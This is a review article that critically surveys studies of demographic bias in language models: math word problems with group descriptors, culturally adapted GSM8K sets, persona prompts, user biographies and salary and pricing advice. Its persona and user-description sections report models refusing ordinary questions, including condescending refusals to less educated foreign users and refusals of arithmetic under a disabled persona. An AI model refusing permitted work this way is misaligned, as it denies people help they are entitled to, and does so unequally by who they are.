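A rise in wrong "more" answers can be offset by a fall in other mistakes, so the total has to be checked separately. We can calculate it by converting the rates for all three answers back into counts. When the final question asked about "less", Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 167 of the 300 problems wrong without a descriptor and between 174 and 200 wrong with one. Wrong "less" answers fell from 75 to between 23 and 63, which offset much of the rise in wrong "more" answers. With neutral wording at the end, the total was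 189 without a descriptor and between 182 and 202 with one. The descriptors changed the kind of mistake a great deal but had less effect on the number of mistakes, so "amplifies errors" is too strong as a general description.

More than half the answers were wrong, which is a lot for sums this easy. The models had to reply in one word, so they couldn't write out their working, and some of the problems need six or more steps. Some mistakes may also not be arithmetic errors. When Shafiei and colleagues read replies that included reasoning in a fixed format, they found that models often did the sums correctly and then described the wrong person. For example, a model might write that Person A spends less, when the expected answer was that Person B spends "more". A one-word reply doesn't show whether the model made this mistake or miscalculated.

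### The group, or any descriptor at all

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors hardly differ between groups on average. It wrongly answers "more" 33% of the time for a White person and 32% for a Black person, and 34% for a man and 36% for a woman. All seven averages lie within 5 points of each other, and all are at least 6 points above the rate without a descriptor. The increase looks more like a reaction to the presence of a descriptor than to race or gender.

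Shafiei and colleagues tested no neutral descriptor, such as "a tall person", so their design can't settle the matter. The demographic version also removes the labels "Person A" and "Person B", which help a reader keep track of who is compared with whom. Some of the rise could come from losing these labels, so a better baseline would be "a person" and "another person".

GPT-4o mini's results are harder to explain this way. When the question about "less" came at the end, the model wrongly answered "more" on 13% of problems without a descriptor, 14% for a Black person (29 of 213) and 41% for a White person (87 of the same 213 problems). The rate was 28% for a woman and 46% for a man. If the Black and White descriptors were interchangeable, a difference as large as the one between them would be extremely unlikely, however much the two sets of mistakes overlapped. When neutral wording came at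 the end, the White descriptor again raised the rate, from 69% to 86%, and the Black descriptor left it at 69%.

So at least one model did react to the specific group, although not in the way one might expect. With the question about "less" at the end, GPT-4o mini got 191 problems wrong when the second person was White and 172 when the second person was Black. It is also unclear who would be worse off because of such errors. Wrongly concluding that a woman does more cleaning than someone else fits a stereotype, but the same mistake about how far a White man travelled doesn't obviously hurt or help anybody.

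Shafiei and colleagues also compare topics and report, for instance, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often wrongly answered "more" for women in problems about personal care. MathComp has only 18 such problems, so one changed answer moves the rate by more than 5 percentage points.

The MathComp researchers also asked the models to reason step by step, which brought most of the directional error rates below 30%. But because of the cost, they tested the demographic descriptors only with one-word answers. MathComp therefore can't show whether a model that reasons step by step still treats the groups differently.

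### Moving a test to another country

Two other studies changed the cultural details in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, but kept the arithmetic the same. The test portion of GSM8K has 1,319 problems, most with American names, prices in dollars and American settings.

In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) adapted 1,198 of these problems for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They had GPT-4o mark everything that might vary between cultures, corrected its work, and sorted the marked items into 54 types. People's names appeared in 87% of the problems, currency signs in 32% and foods in 11%. A script then replaced each item with a local one and left the numbers unchanged.

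Each of 14 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, answered every problem three times and got credit only if all three answers were right. Average accuracy across the models fell by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points, with the smallest drop for Haiti and the largest for Somalia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 0.3 to 1.1 points, depending on the country, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.5 to 5.9. The largest single drop was 6.3 points, for Phi-3 Medium on the Solomon Islands version. The drops were statistically significant for several models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large, but mostly not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

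The strict scoring makes small effects look bigger. If a model has a 98% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it will get three in a row right 94% of the time. At 97%, that falls to 91%, so a drop of one percentage point per try becomes a drop of almost three.

In *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) adapted all 1,319 problems to India, China, Japan, Korea and a mix of African countries. They used five prompt styles to test six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Qwen 2.5 72B, whose results were fairly typical, solved 93.8% of the original problems and between 89.9% and 91.7% of the adapted ones when the prompt included one worked example.

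The largest average drop is 13 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on the African version, but most of it comes from one style of prompt. With that style, the model scored 77% on the original problems, 33% on the African version and at least 73% on each of the other four. Without it, the average drop is 5 points. Gemma 2 9B scored 9% on the original problems with one prompt and 75% with another. Failures to put the answer in the required format would explain such numbers better than culture or arithmetic would. Averaged over the prompts, Gemma 3 27B did slightly better on the African, Chinese and Japanese versions than on the original.

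### Why an adapted problem tests more than a descriptor

Changing "a person" to "a Somali person" only adds one word, but adapting a problem can change what it means. In one of Karim and colleagues' examples, Lisa and Peter sell 64 chocolate bars door to door, in three and a half boxes and four and a half boxes, so each box holds eight bars. In the Pakistani version, two women sell 64 "Sai bhaji". The arithmetic still works, but Sai bhaji is a dish of spinach and lentils, which people don't usually count in pieces or sell by the half box.

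Karim and colleagues report that models also made mistakes when "jija" (a sister's husband) replaced "wife", and they attribute this to unfamiliarity with family structures outside the West. But a model that knows the word could reasonably be confused too, because the problem was written for a married couple.

Changing the currency but keeping the numbers creates another problem, because a normal amount in dollars may be absurd in rupees. Some models read 0.1 Haitian gourdes as 1 gourde, though they handled 0.1 dollars correctly. Karim and colleagues suggest this is because people rarely write gourdes with decimals. This is a weakness for people using a model in Haiti, but it isn't evidence that the model is worse at arithmetic when the problem is about Haitians.

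An adaptation can also leave things out. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), an audit of 1,260 problems adapted by Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, argues that localising a problem takes more than changing names, currencies and places, and also looks at foods, institutions and customs.

Models' familiarity with the original text could also explain part of the drop. GSM8K has been public for years, so models have probably seen many of its problems in training. Any rewording makes a problem less familiar, even swapping one American name for another. Neither study had a control that changed the wording but kept the American setting, so neither can separate the effect of a foreign setting from the effect of new wording.

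Mistral Saba, a model trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia, lost only 0.3 points on each of the Pakistani and Haitian versions. Karim and colleagues see the Pakistani result as a benefit of cultural familiarity, but the model's training doesn't explain the Haitian result.

They also used a language model to sort 18,887 wrong answers by type. Only 4.0% involved units or currency and 4.5% family relationships, while 89% were mistakes in reasoning or calculation. These totals include mistakes on the original American problems, so they mostly describe how the models fail at word problems in general and don't show what caused the extra failures.

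### Changing only the names

GSM-Symbolic, a test set from 2025, turns GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the GSM-Symbolic result as a significant drop in performance when names and numbers change. To study demographic effects, we need to know how much of such a drop comes from the names.

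Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, changed names and numbers separately in 248 problems across nine languages, with five new versions of each problem. Speakers of each language supplied the names. Averaged over the languages, the results for three of the models were:

| Model | Original | New names | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.2% | 89.1% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 84.7% | 72.7% |
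| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 79.1% | 65.9% |

Changing the names lowered these models' scores by about a point or less, while changing the numbers lowered two of the models' scores by more than 12 points. In a check of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the English problems with new numbers, arithmetic errors were far more common than misunderstandings of the language. The new numbers may have been harder to calculate with.

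The English results partly make up for the missing placebo. Replacing the names lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 98.0% to 96.3%, GPT-4.1's from 96.4% to 94.7%, and DeepSeek V3's from 98.4% to 96.6%. These drops are close to the average drops Karim and colleagues found, even though the language and general setting stayed the same. The scoring differs, and with 248 problems a one- or two-point difference could be chance. Even so, a drop of about two points after a change of culture is weak evidence that the culture was responsible.

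Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026) separated the edits further in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*. They translated 250 problems into Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, then made a second version with local names, places, currencies and numerals. On three sizes of Google's Gemma 4, new names lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and new currencies lowered it by 3.0. New places and numerals made almost no difference.

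Changing the names had a tiny effect on average accuracy, but it changed whether the answer was right in 311 of 3,570 pairs of problems. In 159 of these, the model got only the original version right, and in 152 only the version with local names. This is what one would expect if new names disturb the calculation without making it worse overall. When currencies were changed, the model got only the original version right in 100 pairs and only the changed version right in 53, so those changes lowered accuracy overall.

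Abo Mokh and colleagues also took pairs of problems where the model got one version right and the other wrong, and copied its internal values at the changed words from one version to the other. In the best case, this gave the right answer 54.7% of the time. Copying values from the changed words of a different problem worked almost as well, at 52.3%, while values from an unrelated stretch of text gave 35.7%. The changed words clearly matter, but the particular name or place may matter much less. Abo Mokh and colleagues leave that question open.

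### What is known about current models

No one appears to have published a test of demographic descriptors in word problems on the reasoning models of 2026. The closest studies used name changes and local settings, with the models' reasoning turned off or down. Abo Mokh and colleagues disabled reasoning for GPT-5.4, which scored 89.1% on the translated problems and 89.7% on the localised ones. Xu and colleagues set Gemini 3 Pro to the least thinking it allows. Tomar and colleagues say that models with reasoning abilities handle cultural changes better, but they tested six non-reasoning models that they asked to think step by step, which helped some more than others.

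Bigger models seem steadier. When Abo Mokh and colleagues changed all the local details at once, the smallest Gemma 4 model switched between right and wrong on 12.9% of problems, and the largest on 5.6%. Nile-Chat 4B, a small model built for Egyptian Arabic, lost 4.9 points of accuracy on the localised problems. If the same pattern holds for descriptors, the large shifts in MathComp are a poor guide to what a current model would do, especially one that reasons before it answers.

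Testing this on GSM8K would be difficult because models now make so few mistakes on it. Suppose a model's answers change between right and wrong in 2% of counterfactual pairs, and its accuracy is half a percentage point lower for one group. An auditor would need about 6,300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, nearly five times the number of problems in the test set.

Some of the remaining mistakes may also come from flaws in the problems. Enevoldsen and colleagues found a problem about how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than two even numbers in a row. The chances are 50% and 25%, and a model could correctly answer with either the ratio or the difference. If a different descriptor led the model to switch readings, its score would change even though it had made no mistake. A useful test of current models would need harder problems with a single clear reading, and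 a neutral descriptor for comparison.

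## Giving the model or the user a demographic identity

A persona prompt gives the demographic identity to the model itself, rather than to a character such as the shopkeeper in a word problem, whose identity has no bearing on the model's own abilities. In 2023, such prompts could make a model much worse at exam questions. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT-3.5 one of 19 identities, such as "a physically-disabled person", "a religious person" or "an Asian person", in the system prompt, where developers tell a model how to behave. They used three wordings, including one that told the model to adopt the identity and answer strictly in keeping with it, and another that told it to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities.

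The questions came from 24 datasets. Twenty-two were subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two covered Python programming and sports. The model had to show its work. Gupta and colleagues averaged nine runs for each persona and dataset, because the answers varied even at temperature 0.

The physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than the able-bodied one, a relative drop such as from 60% of answers right to 40%. The disabled persona did significantly worse than the persona "a human" on 23 of the 24 datasets. The religious persona's score fell 69% on college chemistry. Race and gender mattered much less. The African persona did significantly worse on four datasets and the Asian persona on one, while "a man", "a woman" and "a Caucasian person" had no significant drops.

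Many of the wrong answers were refusals, such as "As a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations". Yet the model rejected the idea that disabled people are worse at maths when asked about it directly. Refusals made up 58% of the physically disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's, but less than 11% for the personas defined by race, gender or politics.

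Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of personas on questions that the model had answered for both, and some gaps remained. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona. However, that dataset has only 99 questions, and the comparison used one run and one wording.

Some of this comes from the wording of the persona prompt. To mirror a persona's abilities, a model has to estimate them, and ChatGPT-3.5's estimates followed stereotypes. One remedy that Gupta and colleagues tried supports this explanation. When they changed "a physically-disabled person" to "a physically-disabled historian", the gap with an able-bodied historian on world history shrank from 71% to 2.5%. The equivalent change for mathematics reduced the gap from 37.5% to 9%. The model could evidently answer many of the questions it got wrong as a disabled person.

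The pattern was different in other models. With Llama 2, the largest gaps were between races and between genders, and disability mattered little. GPT-4 Turbo showed significant differences between the disabled and able-bodied personas on only two datasets, and none between the races. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 was worse than the June version. With the June version, no two racial personas differed significantly on more than three datasets, but with the November version one pair differed on 23. Part of that increase may come from the method, because Gupta and colleagues tested the November version with one wording and one run, and they found that the wording considerably affected the size of the gaps.

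### A persona that differs by one term

Yin and Huang (2025) turned this kind of test into a score in *DIF*. They told eight open models "You are a helpful American assistant" and instructed them to make sure their responses closely embodied that identity. They then added a group, as in "a helpful Asian American assistant". The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice maths problems under each persona, always taking the most probable token, and Yin and Huang compared the number of correct answers.

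If a model gets $c_0$ problems right without a group and $c_i$ right with persona $i$, then for $N$ personas its bias $B$ and its DIF score are

$$B = \frac{|c_1-c_0|+|c_2-c_0|+\dots+|c_N-c_0|}{N\,c_0}, \qquad \text{DIF} = 100\,(1-\sqrt{B})$$

DIF stands for Demographic Implicit Fairness. A score of 100 means that no persona changed the number of right answers.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had the lowest score. It got 302 problems right without a persona and 165 as a physically disabled American, a relative drop of 45%. It got 210 right as an Asian American and 214 as a Jewish American. Over the 21 personas in the results, the deviations from 302 add up to 698 answers, or about 33 per persona. Dividing that average by 302 gives a bias of 0.11, whose square root is 0.332, so the DIF is 66.8.

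| Model | No group | Lowest persona | Highest persona | Physically disabled | DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 302 | 165 | 307 | 165 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 258 | 207 | 267 | 218 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 356 | 351 | 374 | 366 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 350 | 336 | 356 | 355 | 89.1 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 362 | 352 | 367 | 358 | 89.9 |
| Gemma | 472 | 463 | 477 | 469 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 597 | 584 | 599 | 597 | 91.6 |
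| Llama 3.1 70B | 602 | 590 | 606 | 601 | 91.8 |

Personas hardly change the scores of the two 70B models. Llama 3.3 70B got 597 problems right both without a group and as a physically disabled American. On average, a persona changed its total by about four answers in 1,000. The square root makes this effect look bigger than it is, since a mean deviation of 0.7% becomes a loss of more than eight points on the DIF scale. Yin and Huang chose the square root to make small differences between models visible.

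DIF is calculated from absolute gaps, so it counts improvements as bias. Llama 3.1 8B did better with 17 of the 21 personas than with no group specified. Its Black, Hispanic, Asian and physically disabled personas all scored higher than its White, straight and able-bodied ones. The model is still sensitive to something irrelevant, but a reader who saw only the score of 84.5 might assume that it did worse with minority personas.

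### Random strings, guessing and missing answers

Any extra word in a prompt can change a model's answers, so Yin and Huang also ran 20 personas in which a random string of ten letters replaced the group. The real groups changed the score significantly more than the random strings did in four of the eight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. For the other four, including Llama 3.1 70B, the test gave no clear evidence that the meaning of the words mattered.

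The random string is a better control than most studies of personas have, but a model may treat it as a typing error and ignore it. Without a placebo persona, such as a left-handed American, we can't tell whether the four models reacted to race, religion and disability or to any human trait. A model can also pass the test with a small effect, as Llama 3.3 70B did with its four answers in 1,000.

The small models' scores are also hard to interpret because they are close to chance. The problems come from GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*. Each problem has four options, so guessing gets about 250 out of 1,000 right, with a standard deviation of about 14. Mistral 7B's score of 258 with no group in the prompt is no better than guessing, and Llama 3.2 3B's 302 is only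 slightly better.

Yin and Huang told the models to reply with only a single letter, so the models couldn't write out their working, and a persona had little mathematical reasoning to disrupt. This restriction severely limits a model's arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B got 36% of the problems right here, but in Tomar and colleagues' tests it solved 77% of the original GSM8K problems with one of the prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

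A demographic identity can change which letter a model answers with, or whether it answers with a letter at all. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that small models often strongly prefer certain letters. Two older models answered only B or C to 1,000 problems. The researchers also made ten versions of the test with different wrong options in a different order, and a typical model's score varied between versions with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, or ten answers in 1,000. *ABCD* (2026) shows that a model can score well on a multiple-choice test without understanding the questions. It tested 13 open models on questions and options made of random words, and several scored above 95% by picking up patterns in the test's format.

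Llama 3.2 3B's physically disabled persona got 165 answers right, six standard deviations below the 250 or so that guessing would produce. Answering B every time would also produce about 250 if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. Many replies may have contained no letter, perhaps because the model declined to answer, as ChatGPT-3.5 had. If it failed to give a letter 45% of the time and did as well as before on the rest, it would get 165 right with no loss of mathematical ability. It could also have chosen tempting wrong options. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues saw one tiny model score 17% even though their method always yields a letter. Yin and Huang don't break down the wrong replies, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

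They argue that bias of this kind is a flaw in a model's intelligence, because the more accurate models reacted less to personas. The correlation between accuracy and bias is −0.68, which with eight models is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not in the usual two-sided test. The correlation may also arise because a model that is close to guessing gives the four answer letters similar probabilities, so a small disturbance can change its choice.

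The scores aren't very stable either. When Yin and Huang sampled three replies per problem and took the most common answer, Llama 3.2 3B's DIF was 76.9 at temperature 0.2 and 53.5 at 0.6. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

### Personas that made no difference

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found that personas had almost no effect on models' performance on exam questions. They took 100 MMLU questions from each of 18 subjects and gave the models personas such as "You are a Hispanic person." The personas covered sex, four ethnic groups, and the labels "expatriate", "migrant" and "refugee". Comparing personas within each category gave ten pairs per subject, or 720 comparisons across four models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B). Only five differences were significant, and two remained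 so after a correction for multiple comparisons.

With 720 tests at the 5% level, one might expect around 36 false positives, so finding only five significant results suggests that the tests were too small to detect much. In the exact version of McNemar's test, a gap can't be significant unless the two personas disagree on at least six questions, all in the same direction. With 100 questions per subject, a persona that lowered accuracy by three points would almost always go undetected. Pooling the 18 subjects would have given 1,800 questions per model and a much more sensitive test. The results do rule out anything like the 33% drop in ChatGPT-3.5 as a regular effect of these personas.

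The studies mostly tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The biggest drops in Gupta and colleagues' study were for disability and religion, which Sorokovikova and colleagues didn't include. ChatGPT-3.5 had already shown few significant drops for race and gender in June 2023. Sorokovikova and colleagues also stated the identity plainly, without telling the model to mirror anyone's abilities, and asked for only a letter, which left the model no room to write out stereotyped reasoning, such as that a disabled person can't do maths.

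Sorokovikova and colleagues also read answers from Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. They either let the model write a reply or calculated which of the four letters had the highest probability. Scores varied less with the second method, with an average standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.0. Some of the differences between personas in studies like these therefore come from how the reply is generated and not from the model's knowledge.

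More recent evidence points to small effects in both directions. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 296 questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria, using ten personas, such as a married woman or a professor from one of two Igbo states. A local persona might help with cultural questions like these. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points for GPT-4o mini, fell for Llama 3.3 70B, and changed by 0.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model that reasons before it answers.

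The largest change, a drop of 8.5 points for GPT-OSS 20B, is probably an artifact of the 300-token limit Uzor and colleagues set on replies. The model's reasoning often used up the whole limit, and about 60% of its replies were empty and counted as wrong. The same thing happened to 29% of GPT-OSS 120B's replies, but when the researchers repeated those questions with a limit of 4,000 tokens, every one produced a valid letter. They couldn't do this for the smaller model because the provider had withdrawn it. If a persona makes a reasoning model think for longer, more of its replies will run out of tokens under a tight limit and be counted as wrong.

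### When the description is of the user

People rarely ask a chatbot to pretend to be disabled, but they do tell it about themselves, and some services store what they say for later conversations. Sorokovikova and colleagues found clearer gaps when the demographic identity belonged to the user rather than the model, both in salary advice and when models judged whether a man's or a woman's answer to an exam question was correct. Wherever the difference in the exam task was significant, the model accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong.

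The best-known study of user descriptions is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and told the model to choose one of the options. They used 1,000 science questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Few of the questions call for a number, but all have a fixed answer. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are all old now.

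Some of the biographies are close to caricature. Jimmy from Texas "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing, and Alexei from a Russian village says book learning is not his strong point. With biographies like these, all three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers than they did with no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the caricature may have exaggerated the results.

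A smaller experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret because it used pairs of biographies that had the same hobbies and very similar language, and differed mainly in education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
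| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 26 points lower on the science questions when the user was both Iranian and less educated. Each trait had much less effect alone. Being Iranian made almost no difference if the user was educated, and the model scored only 2.4 points lower for a less educated American than for an educated one.

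GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment, so its drop on TruthfulQA in the main experiment may have come from the way Jimmy and Alexei talk, or from some other detail, rather than from their schooling.

Llama 3 8B scored much lower on science questions with any biography, and lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA it scored highest for the less educated Iranian. Irrelevant text before the question seems to disrupt this small model's answers. Compared with a prompt without a biography, the resulting loss would look like an effect of the user's background, so the educated user from the same country is a better baseline.

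Press coverage left out these exceptions. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* reported that accuracy fell for less educated users from every country and in all three models. But in the experiment it describes, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 44% to as much as 50% for less educated users from Iran and China.

Some of Claude 3 Opus's drop in accuracy came from refusals, which count as incorrect answers. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3.0% to 3.8% for the other types of user. For example, it declined to tell a less educated Russian which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, though it answered "nuclear" when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged 44% of those to less educated users to be condescending, patronising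 or mocking.

Several of the published replies suggest that the model had treated the user's identity as its own. Asked how to beat inflation, it answered in broken English, as if it were Alexei rather than an assistant talking to him, that it knew little of such things and that "in my village" people don't worry about them. In other replies the model addressed the user, and in one it said the question seemed too technical for someone from a small village. The first kind of failure resembles ChatGPT-3.5's behaviour with a persona, while in the second the model judges what the user can handle. Both lower the accuracy score, but a developer would have to fix them in different ways.

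### Follow-ups from 2026

No one seems to have published a repetition of the MIT experiment on the leading models of 2026 yet. The nearest follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics* by Haq and Saldías (2026), compares users who state their identity with users who only write in a dialect. It tested two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, by having them complete the openings of Wikipedia sentences on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The user either stated that he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive, or wrote the instruction in African American English or Singaporean English.

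When the user claimed to be Black, the models refused more often, and their sentences were less similar to the Wikipedia originals. When the user wrote in dialect, refusals almost disappeared, and the sentences were slightly closer to the originals than with standard English. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit words such as "Black" rather than to the way people write. However, similarity to Wikipedia isn't the same as accuracy, and refusing to complete a sentence about race differs from refusing to do arithmetic. The study is more useful as a warning that results for a stated identity may not carry over to people who never state it.

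The same applies to fluency. Alexei says that his English is "not fancy", but most people with limited English write that way without saying so. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese prompts for writing tasks, such as a summary or an email, and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly didn't carry over into the replies, but poor vocabulary and organisation did. For each aspect of fluency that mattered, a one-point improvement in the prompt on a four-point scale raised the reply's quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

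These effects are much smaller than Claude 3 Opus's 26-point loss, although the scales aren't comparable. One possible explanation is that a badly organised request gives the model less usable information, whoever wrote it. Zhou and colleagues tried to keep the meaning constant, and human raters gave the translations 4.1 out of 5 for preserving it. Another language model scored the replies, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters. Maths problems written at different levels of fluency wouldn't need a judge, because the right answer doesn't depend on the wording.

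## Recommended salaries and prices

A recommended salary has no correct answer, so a model can disadvantage a group without making an error an auditor could identify. In experiments on salaries and prices, the gaps between groups range from almost nothing to more than half the amount. Their size depends a lot on what else the prompt says about the job or item.

### Prices with and without a reference number

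Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and five other models, all now old, for advice about a named person. In some prompts, the user wanted to buy a bicycle, car or house from that person and asked what to offer first. In others, the user was hiring the person and asked what salary to offer. The 40 names signalled both race (Black or White) and gender, and GPT-4 answered each prompt 100 times for each name.

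Every purchase prompt had three versions. The first gave no details. The second added a description, such as the make, model and year of the car. The third also gave a market value, such as $15,000 for the car. GPT-4's average opening offers were:

| Item | Information in the prompt | Black seller | White seller | Female seller | Male seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | No details | $74 | $154 | $71 | $156 |
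| Bicycle | Description | $338 | $342 | $334 | $345 |
| Bicycle | Description and value ($500) | $394 | $394 | $393 | $395 |
| Car | No details | $16,410 | $18,718 | $17,357 | $17,770 |
| Car | Description | $8,175 | $8,199 | $8,096 | $8,278 |
| Car | Description and value ($15,000) | $12,315 | $12,461 | $12,409 | $12,367 |
| House | No details | $351,640 | $348,488 | $327,982 | $372,145 |
| House | Description | $275,710 | $302,528 | $294,703 | $283,536 |
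| House | Description and value ($500,000) | $449,412 | $449,675 | $449,525 | $449,562 |

When the prompt gave no details about a bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering a White seller twice as much for it as a Black seller. The seller's name was the only clue to the bicycle's type or condition. A low offer would benefit the user, who is buying, at the seller's expense.

Adding a description of the item almost closed the racial gap for the bicycle and the car, but for the house the gap grew from almost nothing to nearly $27,000. Some of GPT-4's replies included the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. The description gave the city and the house's size and age but not the neighbourhood, which strongly affects the price, so the model filled it in.

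The gaps nearly disappeared when the prompt included a market value. GPT-4 offered about 79% of the value for the bicycle, 83% for the car and 90% for the house, whoever was selling. GPT-4o still offered White sellers about $1,900 more for the house, but that is only 0.4% of the price.

One of the study's other tasks suggests why a reference number works so well. GPT-4 had to estimate a chess player's chance of winning. When the prompt only described the player's skills, it gave men an average chance of 0.85 and women 0.79. When the prompt also gave ratings of 1800 for the player and 1600 for the opponent, the average was 0.76 for every group. The standard formula for chess ratings gives the same answer:

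$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(1600-1800)/400}} \approx 0.76$$

The ratings had turned an open estimate into a question with a nearly fixed answer. A number may not help when no rule converts it into an answer. In a prompt about a city council election, GPT-4 gave Black and White candidates the same average chance of winning, 43%. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the averages became 45% for Black candidates and 52% for White candidates. No formula converts campaign money into a chance of winning, so the model had to interpret the figure.

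In the hiring prompts, the reference number was the candidate's previous salary. When the prompt gave no details, GPT-4 suggested an average of $83,218 for male lawyers and $79,580 for female ones. When the prompt included a previous salary of $128,000, it suggested $128,990 for men and $129,595 for women. The racial gaps in the job offers were small and didn't always favour White candidates. For software developers without further details, the offers were about $1,300 higher for candidates with Black names than for those with White names.

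A previous salary is a riskier reference number than a market value. If a woman's last employer underpaid her, a model that bases its recommended offer on her old salary will recommend underpaying her again. An audit that gives every candidate the same previous salary can't detect this. The pay range for the job would be a better reference number because it doesn't depend on who the candidate is.

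The study's racial comparisons also have a weakness, because all the Black names had the surname Washington and all the White names had Becker. The first names varied, but if one of the surnames affected GPT-4's answers for a reason other than race, the result would look like an effect of race. The comparisons between men and women don't have this problem, because the men's and women's names used the same two surnames.

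### Gender and other influences on pay advice

Whether a gap of $1,000 is large depends partly on how much other factors change the recommended salary. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening salary a new graduate should propose for a job as a programme manager at Google. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and whether the graduate or the hiring manager was asking. This gave 7,600 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 13 times.

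When the graduate asked, GPT-4 Turbo recommended $1,324 more to users with he/him pronouns than to those with she/her pronouns, and GPT-4o recommended $809 more. When the hiring manager asked, neither model showed a significant difference between "he" and "she". With about 12,000 replies for each pronoun, the audit could reliably detect gaps well under 1% of a typical salary.

Other factors had much larger effects. GPT-4 Turbo's average recommendation was $22,907 higher when the graduate asked than when the hiring manager did. That may be reasonable, since the two sides of a negotiation want different things. The difference between models is harder to defend. GPT-4o's average recommendation to graduates was about $34,000 higher than that of the oldest version of GPT-3.5. At the time, ChatGPT moved users from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-3.5 once they used up their allowance, so the time of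 day could have affected the advice more than the user's gender.

Stating pronouns also changed the recommendations, in ways that had little to do with whether the user was a man or a woman. GPT-4 Turbo gave its highest recommendations to users with they/them pronouns, $2,811 above those for users who didn't mention pronouns. GPT-4o recommended significantly more to he/him and they/them users than to users who gave no pronouns. Some of this effect may be a reaction to the sentence about pronouns itself, which few job applicants would include in such a request.

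Geiger and colleagues didn't treat gaps between universities or degree subjects as discrimination, because an employer may legitimately consider either. They found substantial gaps, but many changed from one version of ChatGPT to the next. The models were also very inconsistent in how they treated fictional universities, such as Hogwarts, and fraudulent ones. If a model values real qualifications inconsistently, that is a reason to distrust its advice, in addition to any small gender gap.

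In 2025, Sorokovikova and colleagues found more frequent gaps. They asked four models what starting salary a user should request for a junior or senior job in Denver, in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The prompts described the user by sex, ethnic group or migrant status, and each model answered each version 30 times.

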